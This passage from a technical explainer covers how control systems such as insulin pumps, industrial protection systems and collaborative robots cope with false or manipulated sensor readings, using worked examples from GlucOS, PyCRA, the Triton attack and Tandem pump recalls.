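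Another obstacle is the number of combinations of measurements that could be false. The full Tennessee Eastman plant has 41 measurements, and there are about 1.1 billion ways to choose 10 of them. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) showed that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Checking whether a plant meets the 2q condition is similarly hard. The problem becomes manageable if at least 2q + 1 sensors register each basic pattern in which the process moves (mathematically, each eigenvalue), because a program can then solve for each pattern separately.

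Fawzi and colleagues proposed a shortcut. Instead of looking for the state that requires the fewest false sensors, their program looks for the state with the smallest total disagreement. For thermometers that all measure one temperature x, this means minimising

$$\sum_i |y_i - x|$$

and the answer is the median. For more complicated systems, the shortcut is fast but needs a stricter condition than 2q. Any difference between two possible states must have less total effect on any q sensors than on all the others. A few very sensitive sensors can break this condition, because an attacker who controls them can outweigh the rest.

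### When sensors fail together

All of this depends on most of the sensors being right, and shared causes make that less likely than it seems. Return to the two sensors that each fail on one day in a thousand and, if independent, together on about one in a million. If one failure in twenty has a cause that affects every sensor, they instead fail together on

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

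of days, about 50 times as often. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. Adding a third or a tenth identical sensor would hardly change the figure, because the shared cause would affect those as well.

The defects in the glucose sensors that Abbott recalled had a common cause in the production line. Sensors can also share a power supply, a software update or a technician who calibrates them against the same faulty instrument. Radio interference near a cabinet may affect every probe wired into that cabinet.

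An attacker will look for a component that several sensors share. Suppose a tank has five level sensors and three of them send their readings through one wireless gateway. Someone who takes over the gateway controls a majority of the readings and can set the median to any value. If the engineer splits the sensors across three separate networks in groups of two, two and one, taking over any one network leaves at least three correct readings.

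Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses. A pressure gauge at the bottom of a tank and a radar at the top are unlikely to respond to the same interference in the same way. Their readings also differ more in normal use. If the liquid's density changes, the pressure gauge will show a different level even though the tank is just as full, so the system has to accept larger differences between the readings before it treats one as false.

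Protection can disappear abruptly once too many sensors give false readings. If two of five readings are false, the median is still close to the true value, but if three are false, the attacker can set the median to any value. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) similarly argues that, for learned controllers in radio networks, a safety mechanism's guarantee fails all at once, even though the estimate it relies on may get worse gradually.

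### Why insulin systems have one glucose sensor

An AID system with a single CGM cannot meet the 2q condition for even one manipulated sensor. With a second CGM, the system could detect when the two disagree, and a third would allow voting. But each extra sensor means another insertion through the skin, another patch to wear, and another replacement for the patient or insurer to pay for every week or two.

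People can wear several glucose sensors for a short time. *Accuracy of a Fourth-Generation Subcutaneous Continuous Glucose Sensor* (Christiansen, Garg and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in which 88 people wore two sensors in the abdomen and one in the arm. This arrangement would help when a sleeper presses on one sensor, but it would help less against a defect in that type of sensor, because all three were the same model.

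With only two sensors, a controller could dose from the lower reading, since too much insulin is more dangerous than too little. A falsely high reading from one sensor would then be harmless, but a falsely low reading from either would still make the controller withhold insulin, and with two sensors there are twice as many chances of that.

A second reading from the same CGM five minutes later is not a substitute for an independent sensor. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* points out that a CGM produces a time series rather than independent measurements. If it reads 40 mg/dL too high now, it will probably still read too high at the next cycle.

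A finger-stick test is more independent, because it uses a different device and measures blood directly. It can expose a CGM bias that has lasted for days. But a patient who tests four times a day leaves gaps of about six hours, which is long enough for an overdose. The test also stops being independent if the patient uses it to calibrate the CGM, since an error in the meter then affects both readings. When glucose is changing quickly, the CGM's lag alone can produce a difference of 20 mg/dL, so a mismatch then is only weak evidence of a fault.

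*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* distinguishes hardware redundancy, which uses extra devices, from analytical redundancy, which uses calculation. A physiological model that predicts glucose from insulin and meals provides analytical redundancy. It can reject a sudden jump in readings that is physiologically impossible, or replace missing readings for a short time.

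A model cannot replace the extra sensors, though. The 2q condition assumes a perfect model, and it still requires three sensors to tolerate one that gives false readings when all of them measure the same thing. A real model also lacks information about unannounced meals or approaching illness.

A finger-stick test and a model are more useful together, because the test provides a trustworthy starting value and the model forecasts from it. But these forecasts become unreliable within a couple of hours, so the patient would have to test far more often than most people do.

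### Testing whether a signal is genuine

An active sensor, such as radar or the infrared drop sensor in an infusion pump, emits a signal and measures what comes back. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) extended PyCRA, a defence they had introduced the year before. In PyCRA, the sensor stops emitting at random moments, and any signal it receives during these pauses must have another source.

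Suppose the sensor skips one pulse in 20 at random. An attacker who transmits a false echo every time has a 95% chance of avoiding detection on each pulse, but only a

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%$$

chance of avoiding it for 100 pulses in a row. The defence needs no second sensor and no model of the process.

Other researchers soon found a basic weakness. The sensor's signal also reaches the attacker, who can tell when it stops. If the attacker's equipment stops the false signal before the sensor takes its next sample, the sensor will not detect the attack. A faster sensor makes this harder, but the attacker can also buy faster equipment.

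Later critics also pointed out that PyCRA can reveal a false signal without recovering the true measurement. One proposed addition estimates the missing values from earlier readings, but the critics found that it failed during longer attacks. Frequent or long silences could also leave a controller without data for long enough to lose control. The critics proposed sending several beams so that the challenge varies in direction as well as time.

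None of this works for a thermometer or a CGM, because passive sensors emit no signal to withhold. The nearest equivalent is to test the whole loop with the secret signal described earlier. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) applies that idea to plants with many sensors and actuators. The actuators add the secret signals and can disable closed-loop control that relies on sensors that fail the test.

### Protection systems

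Most of these methods are meant to keep the process running on good information. A protection system has a simpler task because it only has to stop the process. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and in industry it is often called a safety instrumented system.

Suppose a tank's level sensor freezes at 1.9 metres and the controller keeps filling. At 2.8 metres, the liquid lifts a float switch wired to a separate valve, which shuts off the inflow. The float switch does not use the controller's reading, so the cause of the error doesn't matter. The infant incubator's separate air sensor limited the heating attack for the same reason.

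Protection systems often have several sensors checking the same limit and a rule for how many must signal a hazard before the system stops the process. The table assumes that each sensor independently misses 1% of real hazards and has a 1% chance of signalling a hazard when there is none.

| Sensors that must signal a hazard | Real hazards missed | False shutdowns | Sensors an attacker must control to prevent a shutdown |
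|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 |

Shutting down when either of two sensors detects a hazard is the safest choice, but it doubles the false shutdowns, which cost money and can be dangerous in a large plant. Requiring detection by two of three sensors is a common compromise. A shared cause of failure would raise the figures for missed hazards here too, so three sensors connected through the same blocked pipe are little better than one.

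AID systems have no close equivalent to the float switch. Stopping the pump is easy, but deciding when to stop it requires a glucose measurement, and the only continuous measurement comes from the CGM, which may itself be wrong. The main alternative is to limit doses in software.

### The Triton attack

A computer-based protection system can itself be attacked. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware (also called Trisis or HatMan) against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They used it in June and again in August, according to a 2022 notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The US government has attributed the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

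The controllers were Triconex devices, made by Schneider Electric and designed to shut the plant down immediately in an emergency. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the malware could alter the safety controllers' programming. The attackers targeted the logic that was supposed to act on sensor readings, and nothing in these official accounts indicates that they falsified the readings themselves.

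The US industrial response team ICS-CERT, quoted in an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, says a weakened safety system "will not cause a correctly functioning process to misbehave", because it does not control the process. But the damage could be severe if attackers also interfered with the process. A false pressure reading that would normally trigger a shutdown could then lead to an explosion.

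MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) says the August attack targeted and disrupted the plant's safety system. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, reported that some of the controllers entered their safe state and shut the plant down. It believed the attackers caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

The Triton attackers could reach the safety controllers over a network, even though the controllers had a separate function from the rest of the plant. A dedicated device with its own sensors gives little protection against someone who can rewrite its program remotely. The malware worked only on one controller model with a particular version of its software, so a plant with a different make of safety equipment would have been harder to attack in the same way. Some last defences, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens when the pressure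 is high enough, have no software and so can't be reprogrammed over a network.

### A robot that measures its distance from a person

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence and stop when someone comes too close. The International Organization for Standardization's technical specification for these robots, ISO/TS 15066, defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. Marvel and Norcross (2016) explain in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* that the measurements come from an observer system outside the robot.

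The formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out, adds up everything that can happen before the robot has stopped:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop.

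| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks before the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for the person's reach and for errors in both positions | 0.20 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

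The robot must therefore start to react when the person is about 1.09 metres away. If the range sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 metres, the person is only 0.59 metres away when the reading reaches that limit. The person and the robot would together cover 0.89 metres before the robot stopped, so they collide about 0.24 seconds after the reading crosses the limit, with the robot still moving at about half its original speed.

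The allowances in the formula assume that errors are accidental and have a known maximum size. A robot's measurement of its own position is usually very precise, and *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a typical uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres. Most of the measurement uncertainty therefore concerns the person's position. An engineer can measure how much a scanner's readings normally vary and add that amount, but an attacker can cause a larger error. Adding 0.5 metres would cover the error in this example, but the robot would then stop whenever someone came within 1.6 metres, and an attacker might still cause an error of 0.8 metres.

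Learned person detection raises a similar problem. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) describes a system that uses neural networks to find people and body parts in camera images and adjusts a robot's speed based on their distance. The system completed a screwing task in up to 15% less time than conventional safety equipment allowed. The paper presents it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

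Processing time counts towards the reaction time, and in the example above every extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres to the required distance. Engineers can measure that delay and allow for it, but not for a person the network fails to recognise, because the system then has no distance to correct.

A second scanner of a different type, with its own connection to the robot's brakes, would protect against both errors as long as either scanner could stop the robot. An attacker would have to deceive both scanners. The robot would also stop whenever either scanner measured too short a distance, so a dirty lens would interrupt production but would not injure anyone.

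## Limiting the controller's actions and falling back safely

A protection system stops a process when it reaches its hazard limit. Designers can also restrict a controller while it is running, by capping its commands or letting a simpler controller override it. These limits can reduce harm even if a false reading goes undetected. If the system detects one, it needs a safe fallback, which cannot always be a shutdown because some processes are dangerous to stop.

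### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex. A controller that performs well but is too complex to verify runs the process most of the time. A simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly is ready to replace it, and a small piece of decision logic chooses between them. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

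The decision logic has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the process safe. Suppose a tank with a base area of 1 m² must never fill above 2.8 metres, and its net inflow can reach 1.2 m³ per hour. The logic checks the level once a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. In those three minutes the level could rise by

$$1.2 \times \frac{3}{60} = 0.06 \text{ metres}$$

so the logic must switch at 2.74 metres. It does not need to know why the complex controller kept filling the tank, so the same rule protects against a programming mistake, a badly trained network or malicious software. It does need the true level. If the sensor reads 0.2 metres too low, the logic will not switch until the tank has filled to 2.94 metres.

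Another version of the idea leaves the complex controller in charge but reduces any command that exceeds the simple controller's by too much. GlucOS, the experimental insulin system introduced earlier, works this way.

### The three-hour limit in GlucOS

Venugopalan and colleagues assume that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same total amount of insulin over a long enough period, such as the time it takes to digest a meal and absorb its insulin. An algorithm that predicts meals may give insulin earlier than one that only reacts to glucose, but it should not give more overall. The extra insulin it has given at any point therefore indicates how much it is relying on its predictions.

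At each CGM reading, GlucOS calculates one pump command with a predictive model, which can be a neural network, and another with a PID controller that responds only to measured glucose and the pump's records. It then compares their doses over the past three hours. The predictive model's total can exceed the PID controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, and GlucOS reduces any command that would go over this limit. The patient needs the extra insulin if the predicted meal arrives, and otherwise the glucose that the body steadily produces will use it up over the next three hours.

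Suppose a patient needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, which makes the limit 2.4 units. One unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the patient absorbs each dose evenly over six hours. The predictive model gives all 2.4 units for a meal that never comes, and the pump then delivers nothing for three hours. During that time the patient absorbs 1.2 units of the new dose and 1.8 units of earlier background insulin, but needs only 2.4 units. Glucose therefore falls by

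$$(1.2 + 1.8 - 2.4) \times 50 = 30 \text{ mg/dL}$$

from 110 to about 80, and later recovers. If the pump had kept delivering background insulin as usual, the extra 2.4 units would have been enough to lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, which could kill the patient. The limit protects the patient only if the PID controller withholds insulin afterwards.

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the limit on 21 virtual patients in an FDA-approved simulator. They also simulated a malicious model that gave ten times the predictive model's doses. The table shows the average time in range.

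| Model | Adults | Adolescents | Children | All 21 patients | All 21 patients, tenfold doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID controller alone | 88.25% | 81.98% | 77.31% | 82.48% | Not applicable |
| Predictive model alone | 93.49% | 85.23% | 86.6% | 88.44% | 0% |
| Predictive model with the limit | 92.88% | 82.38% | 85.42% | 86.84% | 78.22% |

Without the limit, the virtual patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia under the malicious model, and Venugopalan and colleagues judged that real patients would have died. The limit kept time in range above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. With the non-malicious predictive model, the limit reduced time in range by 1.6 percentage points on average, but in adolescents it removed most of the model's advantage over the PID controller.

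The result under attack was still about 4 points worse than the PID controller alone, so a system that identifies a malicious model should stop using it. The 78.22% figure combines high and low glucose, so it does not show whether patients met the researchers' goal of spending less than 4% of the time in hypoglycaemia. The malicious model gave ten times the right dose, which is a crude attack, and the researchers did not test subtler ones.

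### Checking the patient's response to insulin

The PID controller calculates doses from an estimate of how strongly the patient responds to insulin. Exercise can increase that response within minutes, making the usual dose too large. GlucOS therefore compares the change in glucose it calculates from recent insulin with the change the CGM measures, a check that Venugopalan and colleagues call a biological invariant.

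In an earlier description of the system, Venugopalan and colleagues set a threshold of 30 mg/dL per hour and three responses:

- If glucose falls faster than calculated, but by less than the threshold, GlucOS raises the patient's glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL.
- If the difference reaches the threshold, GlucOS stops insulin delivery and resumes it once the difference is back within the expected range.
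- If the difference stays at or above the threshold for more than two hours, GlucOS alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing.

The version of October 2025 uses a threshold of 30 mg/dL over 30 minutes instead of an hour. If a fall in glucose counts as a negative change, the condition for continuing delivery is

$$\Delta G_{\text{calculated}} - \Delta G_{\text{actual}} \le 30$$

For example, if GlucOS calculates a fall of 20 mg/dL and glucose actually falls by 55 mg/dL, the difference is 35 mg/dL and the pump stops.

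The CGM measures glucose imperfectly, so GlucOS allows for errors of up to 10%. It subtracts 110% of the earlier reading from 90% of the later one to get the largest fall consistent with the readings. This cautious choice has a serious drawback. A steady reading of 150 mg/dL counts as a possible fall of 30 mg/dL (135 − 165 = −30), which uses up the whole threshold. By the published formula, the pump would then stop if GlucOS calculated any rise in glucose.

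Venugopalan and colleagues could not test the check in simulation, because existing simulators do not model sudden changes in a patient's physiology. In 90 days of one person's records, the condition failed 9% of the time. It failed for at least 30 minutes on 49 occasions, but never for longer than 65 minutes, so GlucOS never had to switch to manual dosing for this reason. The researchers reviewed one week in detail and attributed all five failures that week to exercise.

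### Proofs, bugs and one user

A simple controller is trustworthy only if its code is correct. The function that moderates doses in GlucOS has 25 lines, while the core dosing function of OpenAPS, an open-source insulin system, has 1,192 lines and 63 inputs and settings. Venugopalan and colleagues translated the most critical parts of their code into Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about a program. They verified 31 properties across eight functions, including a minimum gap of 4.2 minutes between boluses (doses given all at once).

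The work uncovered nine bugs. Seven involved invalid commands, such as a negative dose or a delivery that ended before it began. The bugs were all outside the core algorithms, mostly in less prominent code such as the user settings, which a reviewer looking for dangerous mistakes might easily have skipped.

The proofs have two weak points. The researchers translated the code by hand, so the version on the phone could differ from the version they proved correct, although they tested both to reduce that risk. The proof of the biological invariant also assumes that the CGM is accurate to within 10% and the pump to within 1%, so it does not cover a sensor that is wrong by 40%.

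A limit on the controller's commands also does not prevent errors that arise after the commands are issued. GlucOS uses a separate program, called a driver, to translate its commands into messages for the pump. A faulty driver that sent the same 2-unit dose twice would give the patient 4 units. GlucOS therefore checks the driver's messages against the original command before they reach the pump. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the researchers altered the driver to add, drop and change commands, and the check detected every alteration. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

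Seven people took part in the real-world study, but six used only an app that warned of low glucose. The seventh, called Bob in the study, used GlucOS to deliver insulin. The published results for his use of the neural network cover one week. His time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% earlier under the PID controller, and he spent no time below 70 mg/dL. This suggests that the system can work in daily life, but one week of data from one person with excellent control is weak evidence of its safety for others. By July 2025 Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model similar to OpenAPS.

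During that week, the PID controller's commands replaced the neural network's 27.1% of the time, and the two agreed another 33% of the time. The limit therefore regularly affected Bob's treatment, and any error in the PID controller would have affected him often.

### When the limit uses the same false reading

Both models in GlucOS calculate doses from the same CGM. If it reads 50 mg/dL too high, the PID controller will bring the reading to 110 and true glucose to 60. If the predictive model then uses its full three-hour allowance, glucose could fall by about another 30 mg/dL:

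$$110 - 50 - 30 = 30 \text{ mg/dL}$$

GlucOS would have enforced its limit correctly throughout, which is the main objection to any limit that depends on the suspect sensor. Venugopalan and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming nobody has tampered with the CGM, and they describe sensor attacks as an important but separate problem.

The biological invariant can still miss sensor manipulation. A constant bias cancels out when GlucOS subtracts one reading from another. A slowly increasing bias can keep the reading level while the patient's glucose falls, so GlucOS measures a smaller fall than it calculated. Venugopalan and colleagues treat a smaller fall as the less dangerous case. This is reasonable when the sensor is accurate, because a smaller fall then usually means that the patient needs more insulin.

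If false readings fell rapidly, GlucOS would stop delivering insulin that the patient needed, and after two hours it would leave the dosing to the patient.

Commercial systems also depend on sensor readings. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care Issues Voluntary Medical Device Correction* describes how the Control-IQ+ algorithm can suspend background insulin based on CGM readings and predicted glucose. This protects a patient whose glucose is falling, but a falsely high CGM reading would not trigger the suspension.

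Such a limit still helps when a sensor is wrong, because it restricts how much worse a learned model can make things than a simple controller would. In the example, the false reading accounts for 50 mg/dL of the fall and the predictive model for at most 30. Without the limit, a network that responded badly to unfamiliar readings could have added far more. Reducing the 50 mg/dL caused by the false reading requires better sensors or limits that do not use the reading.

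### Limits that need no reading

An insulin pump can count the insulin it delivers without using glucose readings. A cap on the total therefore works no matter how false the continuous glucose monitor's readings are, but it also limits delivery when the patient needs more.

Let C be the most insulin that the pump may deliver automatically in three hours, N the amount the patient needs when not eating, and M the amount needed with a large meal. One unit lowers glucose by s. If false readings make the controller use the whole cap when the patient is not eating, the eventual fall is

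$$\text{fall} = s\,(C - N)$$

If the patient eats the large meal, the cap leaves some of it uncovered, and the eventual rise is

$$\text{rise} = s\,(M - C)$$

The worst fall and the rise after a meal add up to s(M − N) for any cap, so lowering the cap reduces the fall by exactly as much as it increases the rise. The table uses s = 50 mg/dL, N = 2.4 units and M = 8.4 units.

| Cap over three hours | Worst fall without food | Uncovered rise after a large meal |
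|---|---|---|
| 3.2 units | 40 mg/dL | 260 mg/dL |
| 5.4 units | 150 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL |
| 8.4 units | 300 mg/dL | None |

Only the lowest cap would keep a patient who starts at 110 mg/dL at the edge of the safe range, and only for one three-hour period. If the false readings continued for nine hours, the pump could deliver the same excess three times, so it would also need a cap over a longer period.

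In a hybrid system, the user can approve the mealtime dose separately, so the designer can set a low cap on the insulin the controller delivers by itself. A fully closed loop has to cover meals automatically, so it needs a much higher cap. Time in range does not measure this added risk of full automation. A designer could restore some protection by lowering the cap overnight, when most people do not eat, but someone with a late dinner or an infection would then get too little insulin.

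Caps on speed give people more time to respond. Suppose the tank has 0.3 metres of free height and a narrow pipe reduces its largest net inflow from 0.6 to 0.3 m³ per hour. The minimum time for a frozen level sensor to cause an overflow rises from half an hour to an hour. But after workers draw off a lot of water, refilling the tank by half a metre takes 100 minutes instead of 50.

Slower movement also makes a robot less dangerous. The energy of a moving arm is

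$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m v^2$$

so halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision by three quarters, but each movement takes twice as long. Limiting the arm's force can help too, although how the designer does it matters. Software that estimates force from the motor's current depends on another measurement, which could also be false. A clutch that slips under a heavy load, or a motor too weak to injure anyone, does not depend on a measurement. Either would make the robot unable to lift some of the things that a stronger one could.

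The motorised bedroom window described earlier could have a mechanical stop that lets it open only 10 centimetres. The room would cool more slowly after a false temperature reading, but the residents would get less fresh air in summer.

### Barrier functions and measurement error

A fixed cap restricts the controller equally throughout the safe range, while a control barrier function imposes a limit that tightens as the process approaches the edge of that range. In the 2010s, Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the form that most engineers now use.

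The designer first chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the boundary. For a tank that must stay below 2.8 metres, h is the remaining height, 2.8 − x. If the original controller requests the command u_c, a safety filter finds the nearest command u that satisfies a condition on how fast h may shrink:

$$\min_u\ (u-u_c)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

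Here α is a positive number that determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 2 per hour, the condition for the tank becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \le 2\,(2.8 - x)$$

The level may rise by at most 1 metre per hour at 2.3 metres, by at most 0.2 metres per hour at 2.7 metres, and not at all at 2.8 metres. The gap below 2.8 metres never shrinks faster than an exponential decay, so the level cannot exceed 2.8 metres. This holds whatever the original controller requests, as long as the model is right and the valve can carry out the filtered command.

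The filter can also allow for a limited measurement error. If the reading y is never more than ε too low, the true level is at most y + ε, and the filter can use that worst case:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \le 2\,(2.8 - y - \varepsilon)$$

Sarah Dean, Andrew Taylor and colleagues proposed a general version of this margin in 2020 for systems that estimate their state with machine learning. With ε = 0.1 metres, the tank stays safe as long as the error is at most 0.1 metres, but it can fill only to 2.7 metres even when the sensor is accurate.

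The guarantee fails if the sensor error exceeds the assumed bound, ε. If the sensor reads 0.5 metres too low, the filter lets the tank fill until the reading is 2.7 metres, when the true level is 3.2 metres, 0.4 above the limit. In general, the level can exceed the limit by the actual error minus ε. A frozen reading is worse, because the filter never lowers the permitted fill rate as the tank fills. If the reading stays at 1.9 metres, the filter allows a rise of 2 × (2.8 − 1.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 metres per hour indefinitely. A tank that started at 1.9 metres could reach the limit in about 34 minutes.

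As in the robot example, an attacker can exceed a margin based on normal sensor variation. Increasing ε to 0.5 metres would cover the larger bias, but the tank could then fill only to 2.3 metres in normal use.

Insulin delivery needs a different barrier, because a filter that waited until glucose was near 70 mg/dL would act too late. It could instead limit insulin on board so that glucose would stay above 70 even after all of it had acted. Leaving aside food and background insulin, the condition is

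$$\text{IOB} \le \frac{y - \varepsilon - 70}{s}$$

With a CGM reading of 120, a margin of 20 and an s of 50, the patient may have at most 0.6 units on board. If true glucose is only 100, those 0.6 units would bring it down to 70. But if the CGM reads 50 mg/dL too high, true glucose is 70, and the same 0.6 units would bring it down to 40.

### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition a system can stay in without causing serious harm until someone fixes the problem. A factory press is in a safe state when it has stopped and a mechanical block holds its moving part. The factory loses production, but nobody gets hurt, even if the repair takes a week. Because a false alarm costs only money, a designer can set the press to stop at the slightest doubt.

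Other systems can stop only for a limited time. If the heating stops when it is 0 °C outside, a house at 20 °C takes about 15 hours to cool to 12 °C, assuming the heat loss used earlier for a closed window. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator may suffer brain damage within minutes of it stopping.

An insulin pump is somewhere between the house and the ventilator. Return to the patient who needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour and absorbs each dose evenly over six hours. When the pump stops, insulin from earlier doses keeps working for a while, so the shortage builds up slowly. After t hours, for t up to six, it is

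$$\frac{0.8\,t^2}{12} \text{ units}$$

One hour after a pump stops delivering insulin, glucose has risen by only about 3 mg/dL, but the rise reaches 30 after three hours and 120 after six. A short stop is therefore a good response to a suspected overdose. An overnight stop is dangerous because pumps normally use only fast-acting insulin, so the patient has no long-acting reserve. Without insulin, the body burns fat and produces acids, and the resulting ketoacidosis can develop within hours and become fatal if untreated.

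A 2026 recall of Tandem Mobi insulin pumps is evidence that unnecessary stops can do serious harm. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a news report on the agency's announcement, some pumps gave false alarms for blocked insulin flow. Each false alarm suspended insulin until the user acknowledged it and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The FDA classified the recall as its most serious type.

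Such reports do not prove that the stopped pump caused every injury, and the announcement does not give the total number of pumps needed to calculate a rate. But 1,248 is a large number for a feature meant to protect patients. Removing the feature would also be dangerous, because a pump that ignored a real blockage would record insulin as delivered when it never reached the patient, and the controller would subtract it from later doses.

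Alternatively, the pump could try delivering insulin again before waiting for the user, which could resolve a brief false alarm overnight. But if the tube really were blocked, pressure could build up and then push several doses into the patient at once, so the pump would have to limit each attempt.

Other recalled Tandem pumps stopped because of faults unrelated to glucose or insulin flow. In an earlier Mobi recall, the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes pumps falsely detecting a motor failure, apparently in the motor that vibrates the pump during alerts. Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction* reports that this error could stop insulin delivery and disconnect the pump from the CGM. It affected more than 17,700 devices, with four reports of serious injury. A speaker problem in Tandem's t:slim X2 pumps could have a similar effect,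 and HCAM's *FDA Alert* reports 59 injuries and no deaths.

A broken alarm is serious because a pump that cannot make a sound or vibrate may be unable to warn its user of an emergency. But stopping insulin in response creates an emergency when the pump is least able to warn the user. A pump with a failed speaker could often keep delivering background insulin and use vibration or the user's phone to signal that it needs replacing.

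A phone app can also cause harm without sending a wrong dose, by indirectly stopping the pump. In 2024 a version of Tandem's app repeatedly crashed and restarted, and according to an FDA recall record, the extra Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until it shut down. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reports that 85,863 devices were affected. A limit on how often the app could contact the pump might have helped, but a limit on commands would not have.

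### Preset delivery

The simplest fallback for an insulin pump is to deliver background insulin at rates that a clinician and the patient have already chosen, which requires neither the CGM nor the dosing algorithm. A 2025 recall relied on this option. RegDataLab's *Z-1520-2025* (2025), a copy of an FDA record, describes a defect in the software that Tandem pumps used with Control-IQ+. According to the FDA's own record, users were told to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and let the pump follow their programmed profile.

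Preset delivery has its own risks, because it does not respond when glucose falls during exercise or rises after an unannounced meal. It also depends on what happened before the system switched. In the earlier example, a CGM that read 50 mg/dL too high caused the controller to give 1.2 units instead of 0.2. If the pump switched straight to preset delivery, the extra unit would still be in the patient's body. It would be safer to withhold background insulin first, for

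$$\frac{1 \text{ unit}}{0.8 \text{ units per hour}} = 1.25 \text{ hours}$$

and then start the preset rate. The patient might still need sugar, because the extra unit can act before the pause has had its full effect.

If the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) had been reading falsely low, the controller would already have given too little insulin, and pausing insulin would worsen the shortfall. A system that detects a bad sensor but not the direction of its error therefore cannot choose the best fallback with confidence. A finger-stick test would reveal the direction, if the patient is awake to do one.

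Many ventilators can similarly fall back to delivering breaths at a preset rate if they stop detecting the patient's own attempts to breathe, and staff can ventilate the patient with a hand-squeezed bag if the machine fails completely. In a factory, a spring can move a valve to a chosen position when power or air pressure is lost, usually closed for fuel and open for cooling water. A heating valve in a building may need to stay partly open in winter, because closing it fully could let the pipes freeze.

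### A model in place of the sensor

A controller can keep adjusting doses when readings are missing if a model estimates them. When a CGM reading fails to arrive, GlucOS switches from the predictive model to the PID controller and estimates the missing values for a short period, for example, up to 30 minutes. If readings are still missing after that, it changes to manual dosing. When the CGM reconnects, GlucOS returns to the PID controller, and it restores the predictive model once it has enough new readings.

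Thirty minutes is a sensible timescale because glucose forecasts lose accuracy quickly. When forecasting two hours ahead, the network that Cinar and colleagues reviewed had a typical error nearly as large as the bias that caused the overdose in the earlier examples.

In the Tandem defect of 2025, even a short loss of the CGM connection could make the pump deliver the wrong amount of insulin. According to RegDataLab's copy of the record, the software estimated glucose trends incorrectly if the reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The defect affected only 85 Mobi pumps, but the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Fallback code runs rarely, so ordinary use may not reveal its mistakes until a patient depends on it.

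When a glucose sensor's signal is lost, a stand-in model can usually start from the last reading before the gap. If manipulation is suspected, however, the last several hours of readings may be false, and the model would have to start from a finger-stick test. If the latest test was six hours ago, preset insulin delivery is the better choice.

### Handing control to a person

Many fallbacks end with an alarm and a request for someone to take over. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* requires users to be able to see or hear alarms, count carbohydrates and test blood glucose as recommended. Most users can do these things when awake, but few can while asleep, and a small child may not be able to do them at all.

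In a 2005 study, Bruce Buckingham and colleagues filmed 20 children and teenagers sleeping with an early glucose monitor. The participants woke to only 29% of individual alarms. When the researchers counted repeated alarms for the same problem as one event, the participants woke during 66% of events. These figures may not apply to newer devices, which may be louder or also alert a parent's phone. But they are a reason for a pump to repeat its alarms, and for designers not to assume that anyone will respond to the first one.

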